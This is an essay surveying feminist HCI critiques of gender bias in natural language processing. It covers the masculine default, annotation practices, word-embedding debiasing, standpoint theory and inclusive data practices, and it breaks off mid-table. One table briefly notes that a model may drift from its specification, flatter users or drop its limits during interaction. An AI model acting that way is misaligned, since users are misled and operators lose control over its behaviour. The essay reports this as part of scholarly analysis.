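# Feminist HCI critiques of gender bias in natural language processing, and the case for inclusive data practices

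## What feminist HCI is and how gender enters language technology

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how designers might improve them. Feminist HCI is the branch that uses feminist theory to criticise and design technology. Since about 2020, its researchers have turned to natural language processing (NLP), the building of systems that analyse, translate or produce human language, such as translation services, voice assistants and chatbots. Engineers build these systems from very large collections of text and speech, and the systems can reproduce the writers' and speakers' habits in talking about women, men and everyone else.

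### From "the user" to language data

Feminist HCI takes its name from Shaowen Bardzell's 2010 paper *Feminist HCI*. She wrote that HCI researchers often pursued goals one could call feminist without engaging with feminism. She also objected that "the user", the field's central concept, had no gender. Designers tested software against general laws of movement and models of the mind, and assumed the results held for everyone. Bardzell instead started from feminist commitments to agency, fulfilment, identity, equity, empowerment, diversity and social justice, and proposed six qualities for design, including pluralism and participation.

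She also distinguished two ways of using feminism. Critique-based work examines an existing design and exposes its unintended consequences. Generative work uses feminist ideas to guide decisions during the design process, and Bardzell wanted more of it. Research on language data has since split in the same way, into papers that find bias in datasets and papers that try to build different datasets. Bardzell and Bardzell (2011) turned to research methods in *Towards a feminist HCI methodology*. They drew on feminist social scientists who had pursued scientific and moral aims together, and outlined how HCI might do the same.

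Feminist HCI is easily confused with gender HCI, an older field. Laura Beckwith and Margaret Burnett at Oregon State University coined "gender HCI" in 2004 for research on how men and women use software. In one of their spreadsheet studies, women with little confidence in their own skill used the debugging features less effectively, while men's confidence had no such effect. Gender HCI researchers take women and men as given groups and ask whether software serves both. Feminist HCI researchers also ask how software, and research on software, help to make the groups what they are. The boundary between the fields is not sharp, and *Searching for Structure*, an overview of the area, instead uses a scale on which gender-aware work examines how gender norms shape the making and use of a technology, and gender-inclusive work aims to design for many genders, including those of users nobody has yet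 thought of.

An example in *Let's Talk about Gender* (Burtscher and Spiel, 2021) shows what the second kind of question adds. Karuei and colleagues (2011) tested how well people feel vibrations at different places on the body, and used participants' gender as a stand-in for body fat distribution. The gender differences they found were neither consistent nor significant. Burtscher and Spiel recommend measuring the body directly if physical traits are what matter. They add that the experimenters noted men's habit of keeping a phone in the front pocket but never asked about women's clothes, which often have small pockets or none.

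Research in feminist HCI and NLP began to connect around 2020. *Adhering, Steering, and Queering* (Strengers, Qu et al., 2020), presented that year at CHI, the main HCI conference, proposed a framework for aligning text-generating systems with feminist HCI qualities. In *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020) offered NLP researchers a method for combining critical reflection on power with technical work, and were trying it on the descriptions in archive catalogues. Os Keyes's HCI critique of software that guesses people's gender from images had already inspired *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, by the NLP researchers Cao and Daumé (2019). *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) counted 83 papers on the subject for 2019 and 107 for 2020. In *Transcending the "Male Code"*, Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre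 (2023) argued that gender bias in NLP was becoming a core area of feminist HCI.

### What "gender" can mean

Much of the NLP work used "gender" to mean several things at once. Cao and Daumé drew on sociology and linguistics to distinguish these meanings. The table follows their distinctions and lists sex and gender identity separately.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | A category that rests on bodily traits, usually recorded at birth | The "F" or "M" on a birth certificate |
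| Gender identity | A person's own sense of their gender, or of having none | Woman, man, non-binary, agender |
| Grammatical gender | A class of nouns that governs agreement with other words | French *la table* is feminine; no one thinks tables are women |
| Lexical gender | Gender in the meaning of a word, whether or not the word points to anyone | "Mother", "Mrs.", or "son" in "Every son loves his parents" |
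| Referential gender | The gender that an expression gives to an actual person | "She", said of one particular librarian |
| Social gender | The roles and traits that social norms attach to people, from which a reader infers a gender | "My cousin is a librarian": many readers picture a woman |

None of these maps neatly onto another. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it, so their referential gender changes while their identity may not. "Policeman" has referential gender when it refers to a particular man, but not in "every policeman needs to hold others accountable". Burtscher and Spiel doubt that even the first two rows can be cleanly separated, because they think social practice upholds the categories of sex as well as those of gender.

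The distinctions matter to engineers because software usually processes only words. If a program finds the pronoun "she" and its designers record the result as "female", they have inferred something in the first or second row of the table from something in the fifth, without evidence. When the guess is wrong, the program misgenders someone, meaning it refers to them with words that do not match their gender.

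### The masculine default

Often a sentence names no gender, and readers supply one. Their choice depends partly on stereotype, as with the librarian. Where no stereotype applies, they tend to assume a man. Seaborn and colleagues cite research in which people assumed that voters, celebrities and characters in books were men when given no description of them. This is the masculine default, the treatment of men or masculine words as neutral or typical.

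Everyday English often treats the masculine as the default. People call a mixed group "guys" but not "gals". "Actor" can mean a performer of any gender, while "actress" refers only to women. Seaborn and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an invented remark, "Guys, he throws like a girl", in which "guys" includes everyone and "girl" is an insult. They trace the analysis to Simone de Beauvoir, who described woman as the "other" against which man counts as simply human.

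The default gender is hard to detect by counting, because speakers leave out what they take for granted. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" appears several times more often in text than "female nurse", and that "female quarterback" is more common than "male quarterback". Someone who counted only these phrases would conclude that most nurses are men.

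Seaborn and colleagues describe a second, related habit, which is using words that don't name a gender but are still associated with one. They call this gendered language. They cite a study by Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, which found that masculine wording in job advertisements attracted men and put women off, even though the women knew they were qualified.

### One sentence on its way through a system

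In the sentence "The surgeon called the nurse because she was running late," "she" could grammatically refer to either the surgeon or the nurse. This sentence could end up in the data for a translation system.

**Collection.** The sentence comes from a news site or from a crowdworker paid to write it, and in both cases it reflects somebody's habits. Stańczak and Augenstein note that available texts mainly discuss and quote men. Paid writers have their own habits, including a tendency to write about a man when the person's gender isn't specified.

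**Filtering.** Developers remove duplicates, garbled pages and abusive text. The text about the surgeon and the nurse stays in the data, but a post in which a queer writer affectionately uses a reclaimed slur may be removed. Seaborn and colleagues observe that filters can misclassify such language as abuse. They also warn that an assistant trained on data containing no abuse may be unable to recognise it or respond to it.

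**Annotation.** People label the data, for example by marking whether "she" is the surgeon or the nurse. Cao and Daumé tested what annotators rely on. They took Wikipedia passages with one pronoun and two possible names, and removed clues to gender in various combinations. They swapped "he" and "she" for "they", "xey" or "ze", cut first names to initials, replaced words like "sister" with "sibling", and deleted titles like "Mrs." Crowdworkers then said whom the pronoun meant. Accuracy fell significantly when the pronouns carried no gender, and names mattered too. Gendered nouns and titles made no significant difference, probably in part because they were rarer (titles occurred in only 3% of the passages). Cao and Daumé conclude that annotators rely mostly on social stereotypes. The drop in accuracy shows that annotators use gender to decide whom a pronoun means. It is weaker evidence of how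 often gender misleads them, since a pronoun is frequently a fair clue.

During training, a program adjusts a model until its output fits the labelled examples. Developers usually set aside part of the data for testing. If that part comes from the same source, it has the same skew, and a model can score well by reproducing it. Design decisions also matter, because a program with a fixed list of pronouns cannot recognise one that its designers left out. Cao and Daumé ran five freely available systems on 95 documents, including articles about non-binary people, pieces from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. Every system detected at least 95% of the "he" and "she" pronouns. On average, the systems detected about 90% of the cases of "they" and about 13% of neopronouns (pronouns beyond he, she and they, such as "xe" or "ze"). Two systems never detected a neopronoun. All five date from 2017 or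 earlier, so the figures describe an older generation of software.

Developers tune a general model for a particular purpose. For chatbots, they commonly ask people to write example answers or to rank the model's own. If most raters rank answers with male surgeons higher because those seem more natural, the model shifts towards male surgeons, whatever its original training text contained.

Gender can enter a system's output during translation. The English words "surgeon" and "nurse" don't specify gender, but French has *chirurgien* and *chirurgienne*, *infirmier* and *infirmière*, so a system translating a sentence with both words has to choose a form of each. Commercial translation systems have often chosen the masculine form for "surgeon" and the feminine form for "nurse". If the user posts the translation online, the next company to collect text from the web may include it as another training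 example.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers sort the resulting harms into two kinds, using a distinction that Stańczak and Augenstein take from the scholar Kate Crawford. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group or leaves it out. It includes stereotypes, derogatory terms, under-representation and failure to recognise people at all. It also includes what Crawford calls ex-nomination, in which one category becomes the norm by going unnamed, as when men are called "politicians" and women "female politicians". The masculine default is a harm of this sort. Allocational harm comes from how a system distributes opportunities and resources, as when screening software ranks down women's job applications.

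A single failure can both deny someone an opportunity and misrepresent them. Cao and Daumé imagine software that extracts work experience from résumés and assumes that a person's pronouns never change. It may miss the jobs a candidate held before transitioning. He would then lose a chance at the post, and part of his life would be missing from the record. In another of their cases, a grammar checker flags an error every time an author writing an autobiography in the third person uses the pronoun "hir". The checker harms this author by repeatedly treating the pronoun as a mistake and by working worse than it does for others, even though no job or loan is lost.

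Writers define allocational harm differently. Stańczak and Augenstein include cases where a model performs better on data about the majority gender, while Cao and Daumé list poor quality of service separately. A claim that a system causes "allocational harm" may therefore mean that people lost jobs, or only that an error rate was higher.

### The technical remedy and its failure

By the time feminist HCI researchers took up language data, NLP already had a remedy of its own, called debiasing: a technical change to data or a model meant to lower a chosen measure of bias. The best-known version worked on word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program computes from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. To measure the similarity of two vectors of length one, multiply them number by number and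 add up the results. A word's gender score is then its similarity to "he" minus its similarity to "she":

score(*w*) = *w* · *he* − *w* · *she* = *w* · (*he* − *she*)

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. If "he" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "she" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), they differ only in the first number.

| Word | Vector | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Score |
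|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.28, 0, 0.96) | −0.168 | 0.168 | −0.336 |
| receptionist | (−0.28, 0.576, 0.768) | 0.293 | 0.629 | −0.336 |
| captain | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.936 | 0.600 | 0.336 |

A negative score means that the word leans towards "she", a positive one that it leans towards "he".

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an embedding that Google had computed from news articles, which represented each of three million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. Simple arithmetic on the vectors completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". To remove such associations, they first took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and computed the single direction that best accounted for the differences within the pairs. Next they used dictionary entries to list 218 words that have gender by definition, and extended the list to 6,449 with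 a classifier. They then subtracted the part of every other word's vector that lay along the gender direction and rescaled the rest to length one. Lastly, they adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" was equally close to both.

Debiasing worked by Bolukbasi and colleagues' own measure. They generated 150 analogies on the pattern of "she" and "he" and had ten US crowdworkers judge each one. A majority of the workers found a stereotype in 19% of the analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of the embedding's usefulness hardly changed. The researchers also noticed that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because "receptionist" and "softball" both had female associations, although neither word names a gender. Their main measure could not capture this indirect effect. They saw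 encouraging changes in this example after debiasing, but acknowledged that they had no ground truth against which to measure such effects.

The invented vectors show why the indirect effects matter. Setting the first number of each word's vector to zero and rescaling turns "nurse" into (0, 0, 1), "receptionist" into (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "captain" into (0, 1, 0). All three gender scores are now zero, but the words keep their old neighbours. The similarity of "nurse" to "receptionist" falls only from 0.82 to 0.80, and "captain" is still far from "nurse".

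In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found the same thing in the real embedding. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, as scored before debiasing, and used a standard algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% in the original embedding and about 50% expected by chance. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. A method by Zhao and colleagues, which tried to confine gender to one number during training, left somewhat less gender information recoverable by grouping (85.6%) but more by classification (96.5%).

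These experiments establish that a program can still use the information, but they do not show a program using it against anyone. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men through stereotyped cues even if no gendered word appears in its input, and they argue that debiased vectors leave ample opportunity for this.

Feminist critics object to how gender bias is measured as well as to the results. A score that runs from "he" to "she" has no place for "xe", and it treats masculinity as one thing, the opposite of femininity. Seaborn and colleagues make this criticism of both embedding methods and gender-swapping, which exchanges masculine and feminine words in a dataset. Writing from queer studies, Calado argues in *Some Myths About Bias* (2025) that binary thinking extends beyond the two genders and limits what such techniques can achieve. A more practical difficulty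 is that someone must decide which words should be neutral, and Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that their choice was subjective.

They also argued that even if embeddings only mirror society, software should at least not amplify the bias, and a less biased tool might help a little. Little in the feminist criticism contradicts that. Newer language models compute a new vector for each word in its context, so this particular procedure is now obsolete, but Gonen and Goldberg's explanation for its failure remains relevant. The bias came from the text and lay in the relations among thousands of ordinary words, so subtracting one direction could not remove it. That is a good reason to examine the text and the people who select and label it, though it does not prove that different text would produce a fairer system.

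## The theoretical argument for plural and situated data

The failure of debiasing gives engineers a reason to look at the text, but it does not tell them what better text would be. Feminist HCI researchers take their answer from feminist philosophers of science, who were disputing how a knower's social position affects knowledge decades before today's language models existed. Applied to datasets, the argument has four steps:

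1. People make data from particular social positions.
2. In an unequal society, the position of the dominant group tends to pass for neutral.
3. A model trained on such data learns that position and spreads it.
4. Dataset builders should therefore include several positions and say whose they are.

No single author sets out the argument in quite this form, and the recommendation does not follow from the other three claims alone. Even if every position is partial, a company could keep its one position and honestly label it as partial. The argument needs a further reason to include several positions, and many feminist writers find one in standpoint theory.

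### Data come from a position

The starting claim draws most on Donna Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988), an essay on what feminists should mean by objectivity. Haraway disliked both existing answers. The first, from some sociologists of science, treated every scientific claim as a move in a struggle for power. She had found this view useful against hostile science, but it left feminists unable to say that anything was true, including their own findings. The second, the textbook picture, showed a scientist who observes the world from no position within it. Haraway called this "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere".

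Haraway's alternative is situated knowledge, the idea that all knowledge comes from a particular place and body. She starts with examples of how animals and machines perceive. A dog sees little colour but smells a great deal, and a space probe sends back digital signals that people turn into coloured pictures of Jupiter. Each picks up something real, but its particular equipment misses other things. Haraway concluded that knowers are objective when they can say where they are looking from and answer for what they see.

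*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case that shows what positionality adds to ordinary talk of bias. Some online platforms require users to register under their real names. An engineer could measure whether the checking software wrongly rejects some groups' names more often than others'. But even if the error rates were equal, somebody would still have decided what counts as a real name and that the platform needs such a rule. Those decisions make up a position on names that error rates don't reveal.

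The claim that data come from a position is hard to deny if it means only that somebody chose the text and wrote the labels. It supports the case for plural and situated data only if the position of the people making those choices affected the data. Position has little effect on a letter count, since any two people counting the letters in a document should get the same number. It clearly mattered when Cao and Daumé's annotators used gender to decide whom a pronoun meant. Philosophical argument can't establish in advance how much position matters, so this has to be investigated for each dataset.

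### How the dominant position passes for neutral

The philosopher Sandra Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) explains why one position can go unnoticed even though everyone has one, and the explanation also applies well to datasets. Scientists repeat one another's experiments. When observers hold different values, their results differ, which reveals the influence of those values. But when all the observers share an assumption, repetition confirms it. Harding points out that scientific method has no procedure for identifying such assumptions, let alone removing them.

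Dataset builders check labels by repetition, giving the same item to several annotators and measuring how often they agree. If five annotators all picture the surgeon as a man, agreement is perfect and the label looks reliable. Measuring agreement can reveal a careless annotator or an unusual opinion, but not an assumption that all the annotators share, and the masculine default may be one.

Harding uses this point to separate two feminist views of science. Spontaneous feminist empiricists, as she calls them, blame sexist results on bad science and want researchers to follow the existing rules more carefully. Standpoint theorists agree that carelessness is part of the problem but think the rules themselves are too weak. Debiasing resembles the empiricist remedy because engineers keep the usual procedure and add a correction for an error they already know about.

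Standpoint theory goes back to Hegel's idea that the relation between master and slave is easier to see clearly from the slave's life, and to the Marxist writers who applied it to workers. Feminists reworked it in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock and Patricia Hill Collins among its developers, along with Harding and Haraway. The theory's central claim is that the activities of people at the top of a social hierarchy limit what they can understand about it, so research should start from the lives of people lower down.

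Smith's example is housework and care. In the societies she describes, women do most of the work of looking after bodies and the places where bodies live, which frees men in the ruling groups for abstract work. The better the women do it, the less the men notice that it is work. A sociologist who starts from the men's lives may never ask who does the housework, while one who starts from the women's lives will ask why it fell to them. The answer may lie in the economy or the law rather than in the women's experience. Harding writes that marginalised lives supply the problems and the research agenda, but not the solutions.

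Harding calls her standard "strong objectivity." She argues that the usual standard is not rigorous enough because it leaves the most widely shared beliefs unexamined. *Objectivity for Sciences from Below* contrasts strong objectivity with the "weak objectivity" of supposedly value-free science, and starts from the experience of people whom the sciences have traditionally excluded. For a dataset of job titles, that might mean asking people who do unpaid care what the categories leave out before checking whether the existing labels are consistent.

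One can accept much of this without accepting standpoint theory. Harding herself credits the philosophers Helen Longino and Lynn Hankinson Nelson with versions of empiricism in which social values inevitably influence science, sometimes for the better. A dataset builder who agreed with them could still want varied annotators, because varied people are more likely to disagree and so expose one another's assumptions.

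### Relativism and essentialism

Critics often suspect situated knowledge of relativism, because if every account comes from some position, there seems to be no reason to prefer one to another. Haraway answers that relativism is another god trick. Someone who declares all positions equal claims to view them from no particular position, and so avoids having to answer for any of them. Harding distinguishes the fact that people hold different beliefs from the idea that those beliefs are equally valid. Sexist scientists once held that women's wombs wander about their bodies when they study mathematics, and she does not think this belief is as true as its denial.

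The reply that some positions are better starting points answers the charge of relativism, but anyone who makes it has to show which positions are better, and for which questions. If the writer of the sentence about the surgeon and the nurse meant one of them by "she", an annotator who picks the other is wrong, whatever their background. Whether a joke about nurses demeans women has no correct answer fixed in this way, so the case for giving extra weight to nurses' or women's labels is much stronger for the joke than for the pronoun.

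The other familiar objection is that talk of "women's" views assumes that women share one. Harding denies this. She writes that feminist knowledge has started from the lives of rich and poor women, European and African women, lesbians and heterosexuals, which are opposed to one another in important respects. She adds that a thinker need not belong to a group to start from its members' lives, as Hegel reasoned from the slave's position without being a slave. Haraway also rejects the idea of a single feminist standpoint. She warns against romanticising people with less power, whose views need criticism like anyone else's, and adds that they may adopt the dominant outlook themselves.

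This is a good defence of the theory, but it weakens one popular use of it. By Haraway's and Harding's own account, hiring equal numbers of women and men to label text does not give a project a feminist standpoint. A standpoint takes critical work, and an annotator's gender doesn't show whether they have done it. A balanced group may still help by producing disagreement, but that depends on how the annotators label the text.

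### How models learn a position and spread it

The embedding experiments showed that models absorb associations from their training text, but models can also exaggerate them. Suppose that in some dataset 70% of the sentences about surgeons use "he" and 30% use "she". A model that learned these proportions exactly, and then always wrote the likeliest word, would produce "he" every time. If it instead chose at random in proportion to the probabilities, it would write "he" about 70% of the time. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a setting that someone chose later.

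Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, call such models "status quo machines" because they favour the centre of a probability distribution, whereas feminists often learn more from the outliers. Klein and D'Ignazio, following Wendy Chun, also suggest reading a model's biased output as a sign of what needs to change, just as climate scientists calculate the most probable future partly so that people can avoid it.

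Murray-Rust and colleagues give the fullest account of how a position gets into a model. They describe a stack of layers, and at each layer they distinguish the positions of the people who create it, the behaviour those people intend, and the enacted behaviour, which is what the system does in practice. The table summarises their scheme.

| Layer | Whose position enters | What they intend | What can happen |
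|---|---|---|---|
| The world of texts | Authors, mostly unaware of the model | To inform, joke, persuade or deceive | A model repeats satire as fact |
| Corpus | People who collect and filter text | To keep useful text and remove harmful text | The filter removes a minority's ordinary speech |
| Training and fine-tuning | Annotators, raters and safety staff | Behaviour that matches a written specification | The model departs from the specification |
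| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Product teams and their clients | A set identity, tone and list of limits | The model's usual manner persists under the assigned one |
| Application and interface | Designers | Cues about how to read the answers | Users rely on confident answers whether or not they are accurate |
| Interaction | The user | A requested task, stance or role | The model drifts, flatters or drops its limits |

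Their clearest case of a gap between intention and result is C4, a large collection of web text. Its makers meant to filter out harmful content, but the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. Someone had to examine what was missing to discover this, because neither the makers' stated aims nor a list of their identities would have revealed it.

Murray-Rust and colleagues also noticed that developers publish intentions for almost every layer, usually in the language of neutrality. Statements about the people involved mostly concern annotators and users, who have the least power. Audits of enacted behaviour usually come from outsiders.

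The layers support the argument about datasets by making it more plausible that a position can carry over from text to output, but they also show how many people could cancel the effect of better text at later stages. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the conversation accounted for about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. The questionnaire was about politics rather than gender, but the result is a reason not to assume that a corrected corpus will produce corrected answers.

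### Bias or positionality

Murray-Rust and colleagues want to go further and replace the word "bias". Bias is a deviation from some standard, which people who use the word often leave unstated. If a screening program shortlists half of the qualified men and under a third of the equally qualified women, discrimination law provides a standard. But a bedtime story about a surgeon involves no decision to audit, and nobody can say what the unbiased story would have been. For writing of this kind, they would ask where the text comes from and who will take responsibility for it. They call this positionality, a term social scientists already use for the position from which a researcher studies other people.

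Murray-Rust and colleagues concede that a model has no life and cannot answer for anything, but they defend the term because users treat a chatbot's output as if somebody were speaking, and often believe it more than they should. They also respond to the worry that they have taken an idea built by and for marginalised people and handed it to corporations. They reply that they are using it for criticism, to explain why people believe machines too much, whereas Black feminists used it to explain why people believed Black women too little.

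They also accept that "bias" works well where a law, a protected attribute or a benchmark supplies the standard from outside. A rejected job applicant needs a measurable disparity to take to court, and a description of the software's position would be a poor substitute. Even outside the courts, critics need a standard, whichever word they use. A critic who wants to change a translation system that translates every surgeon as a man must say what is wrong with it, however thoroughly they describe its position.

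### The rival view from everywhere

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes that large language models might offer a "view from everywhere" rather than from any single position. Neuman starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose the rules of a society without knowing their own class, race, gender or talents, so that nobody could favour themselves. Feminist and other critics answered that nobody can set aside a lifetime's experience, and that a person told to forget race must also forget what racism does. Neuman suggests that a model could instead reach impartiality by drawing on many identities, since it has no identity of its own to forget and has absorbed descriptions of a vast number of others.

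Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and raises many of the objections himself. Affluent, educated people produce and preserve more text than others do, and marginalised groups are often described by outsiders. A model's answers might sound fair because it is impartial, but they might also sound fair because it averages its sources, imitates professional English prose, or uses a manner that developers rewarded during tuning. One of his proposed tests for telling these apart is to describe disputes among invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and then substitute familiar groups while keeping incomes and risks the same. If the model's decisions changed, it would be responding to the labels.

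Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that nobody has trained a model on everything. Particular people sampled the text, filtered it and rated the answers, so the supposed everywhere is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Haraway anticipated the dispute in 1988, when she wrote that relativism and claims to total knowledge both promise a view from everywhere and nowhere at once.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 language models with those of human adults, using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Unlike the adults' explanations, those of all 13 models were concentrated in the top two stages. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the models differed from the adults by about 0.20 to 0.76. The models were also far more consistent across dilemmas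 than people are, and some gave higher-stage reasons for lower-stage choices.

If the models expressed the whole range of human views, we would expect a wider spread of results. The result fits Neuman's own suspicion that models are rewarded for an institutional manner at least as well as it fits his hypothesis. It does not refute his hypothesis, since an impartial judge need not reason like the average adult. Kohlberg's stages also reflect a particular standpoint. He built them from interviews with boys, and the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that the stages undervalued the way many women reason about care. The researchers use the stages as a convenient baseline and do not claim that the models have developed morally.

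### Including several positions and saying whose they are

Two sets of feminist guidelines make the recommendation usable for dataset builders. The older is Bardzell's list of six qualities for design. The table applies these qualities to the decision of whether a filter should delete posts containing a slur that queer writers have reclaimed.

| Quality | What it asks of designers | Applied to the filter |
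|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | To question norms that pass for universal and raise the standing of marginal groups | Does one list of banned words suit everyone who uses them? |
| Participation | To involve the people affected in making and judging the design | Can queer writers change the decision, or only comment on it? |
| Advocacy | To work for a fairer society while questioning their own idea of one | Is the aim to avoid complaints, or to keep queer people's language in the data? |
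| Ecology | To consider effects beyond the immediate user | What will later models fail to recognise if these posts disappear? |
| Embodiment | To take bodies, feelings and lived experience seriously | How does the word strike a reader who has had it shouted at them? |
| Self-disclosure | To make visible how software affects and defines the people who use it | Will the builders publish the list and their reasons for it? |

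Embodiment may be a reason to delete the posts for some readers, but pluralism and ecology are reasons to keep them. A sensible compromise would be to keep the posts, record how the writer uses the word, and let the makers of a children's product leave them out. Banning the word outright is easier but can do unexpected damage. Strengers and colleagues mention research on word lists in which a ban on a slur for Pakistanis also blocked any reference to Pakistan.

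The newer guidelines come from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's 2020 book *Data Feminism*. Its seven principles for data work are to examine how power operates, challenge unequal power, question binaries and the hierarchies behind them, value knowledge from emotion and bodily experience, consider context, bring several perspectives together (as in Bardzell's pluralism), and make labour visible. In 2024 Klein and D'Ignazio restated these principles for AI and proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent. The principles overlap with Bardzell's qualities but focus more on money and work. Making labour visible, for instance, would require a company to acknowledge both its engineers and the low-paid annotators in Kenya and elsewhere who screen offensive text.

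The two proposed additions complicate the case for inclusion. Builders who want a dataset to represent more kinds of people will be tempted to collect more text without asking permission, and processing more text takes more electricity and water. If they do ask, the people they most want to include may say no. Klein and D'Ignazio want people to be able to refuse, even if the resulting dataset represents fewer views.

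Getting varied people to label the data is not enough either, because of what builders usually do next. Suppose that one in five possible annotators reads a certain post as a friendly use of a reclaimed slur, and the rest read it as abuse. The builder picks three annotators at random and keeps the majority label. The post ends up as "friendly" only if at least two of the three read it that way:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

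If three randomly chosen annotators label each item and the majority decides, a reading held by 20% of people becomes the final label about 10% of the time. With five annotators the figure drops to about 6%, so hiring more people from the same pool makes the minority view rarer in the finished data. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that much work on aligning models with human values consists of averaging, and they would preserve the disagreement instead. Haraway also opposed adding up partial views to form a whole.

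Keeping every label avoids this loss, but the builder must still decide how much each should count. Neuman considers weighting voices by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and concludes that no choice is neutral. He also rejects asking a model to stand in for the missing people. A model instructed to answer as a poor woman does not face eviction, and a government that consulted the model would still not have consulted any poor women.

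### Pluralism and advocacy

The same guidelines ask designers both to welcome many views and to take a side, and these aims can conflict. Some people believe that housework is women's work. A strictly plural dataset would include that belief alongside feminist views, but an advocate for equality would hardly want a model to give them equal weight.

Strengers and colleagues show what taking a side might look like in generated text. The first of their framework's three options, adhering, means following current practice and removing signs of gender. Steering means pushing against the norm, for example by describing nurses as men. Queering means unsettling gender categories themselves, often playfully. They tried all three on an invented headline, "Men need to do more to help around the home, study finds", in which the word "help" implies that housework is women's responsibility.

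In the adhering version, everyone needs to do their bit. Strengers and colleagues reject it because it hides the underlying problem, which is that men do less housework. They prefer their steered version, which calls on men to do their equal share. The queered version raises the question of whether children should do all the housework. They write that it might start a conversation but might also distract from the inequality.

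In their job advertisement example, by contrast, removing masculine wording is useful and already common, though it may not be enough to correct a serious imbalance. Using stereotypically feminine language might attract more women, but it would repeat the stereotype. The right treatment therefore depends on what the text is for. It also depends on what is true, though the framework does not make this test explicit. One study found men doing less and did not ask about children, so a news program that reported otherwise would be wrong, however progressive its purpose.

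Strengers and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is speculation. They wrote the examples themselves and did not test them on readers. They also admit that their assumptions about gender were Western and largely heterosexual, and that a designer could steer users without telling them. They propose self-disclosure as a safeguard, meaning that designers should publish their aim and the assumptions behind it.

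Haraway would deny that there is much conflict to resolve. She wanted conversation that is "power-sensitive, not pluralist", in which people take account of who usually gets heard. Her position is consistent, but it is incompatible with claiming that plural data are neutral between feminists and their opponents. It also leaves open who decides. Some projects address this with a tactical consensus, a negotiated agreement on labels that holds for only one context. A builder can at least separate recording labels from choosing which to train on, by storing a sexist label with its source and then openly deciding not to train a model to imitate it.

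### When inclusion exposes people

Being in the data can endanger people as well as help them, although the argument so far has assumed that they gain from it. Klein and D'Ignazio describe a "paradox of exposure," in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted may also face the most danger from it. A speech system trained without trans women's voices may serve trans women badly. A collection of their voices would help the system's engineers, but it could equally help someone build software to identify trans women.

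Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a scholar of data ethics, has argued that a promise of inclusion can make a harmful system look more acceptable while its owners keep all their control over it. Os Keyes, who has criticized software that guesses gender from images, has argued that data systems that accommodate trans people can continue to monitor and control them. On this view, a more accurate system may be worse if its purpose is bad.

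Disclosing annotators' positions also risks identifying them. Dataset builders may want to publish each annotator's gender, age and home town to show whose positions the data contains. If only one non-binary person from a small town took part, anyone who knows the town can identify them. Builders can publish totals for larger groups or let annotators decide what to reveal, but readers then learn less about the annotators' positions.

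Klein and D'Ignazio reply that builders should ask whether a project is appropriate at all before starting it, and should work through the possible harms with the communities concerned. Their starting point for consent is a model from Planned Parenthood, the US reproductive health organisation, which requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They note that feminists have criticised such models as too focused on the individual, which matters for data because one person's data can expose a whole group.

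Reversible consent is especially hard to honour, because deleting someone's post from a dataset does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it or remove copies that other companies have made. Specific consent is almost as hard, because nobody knows what a general-purpose model will eventually be used for.

These replies turn the objection into a condition on the original recommendation. Adding people to a dataset is defensible when they can refuse and when they keep some say over how the data is used afterwards. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, meets this condition with the text and speech behind its language models. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe its licence, under which the community governs the data as *taonga*, a treasure. Speakers of the language can then help improve the software without giving every other company the same right to use their words.

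## Reviews of published research: how papers define bias and gender

Harding's argument suggests that researchers will leave unstated the assumptions they all share. Several groups have checked this for NLP by collecting published papers, reading each one with the same list of questions, and counting how many authors define bias, name the people it harms or explain what they mean by gender. These counts describe how researchers write, not how their systems behave. A translation system may work well or badly for women whether its developers defined bias clearly or vaguely.

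### Motives and measurements

Later reviews start from *Language (Technology) is Power*, by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020). They wanted to include every paper available before May 2020 on social bias in systems for written language. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, for "bias" and "fairness", followed citations in both directions, and checked machine-learning and HCI conferences for anything they had missed. They found 146 papers, 54 of them on embeddings.

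They sorted each paper twice, first by the harm it cited as motivation and then by the harm its technique measured or reduced. A paper could fall into several categories.

| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
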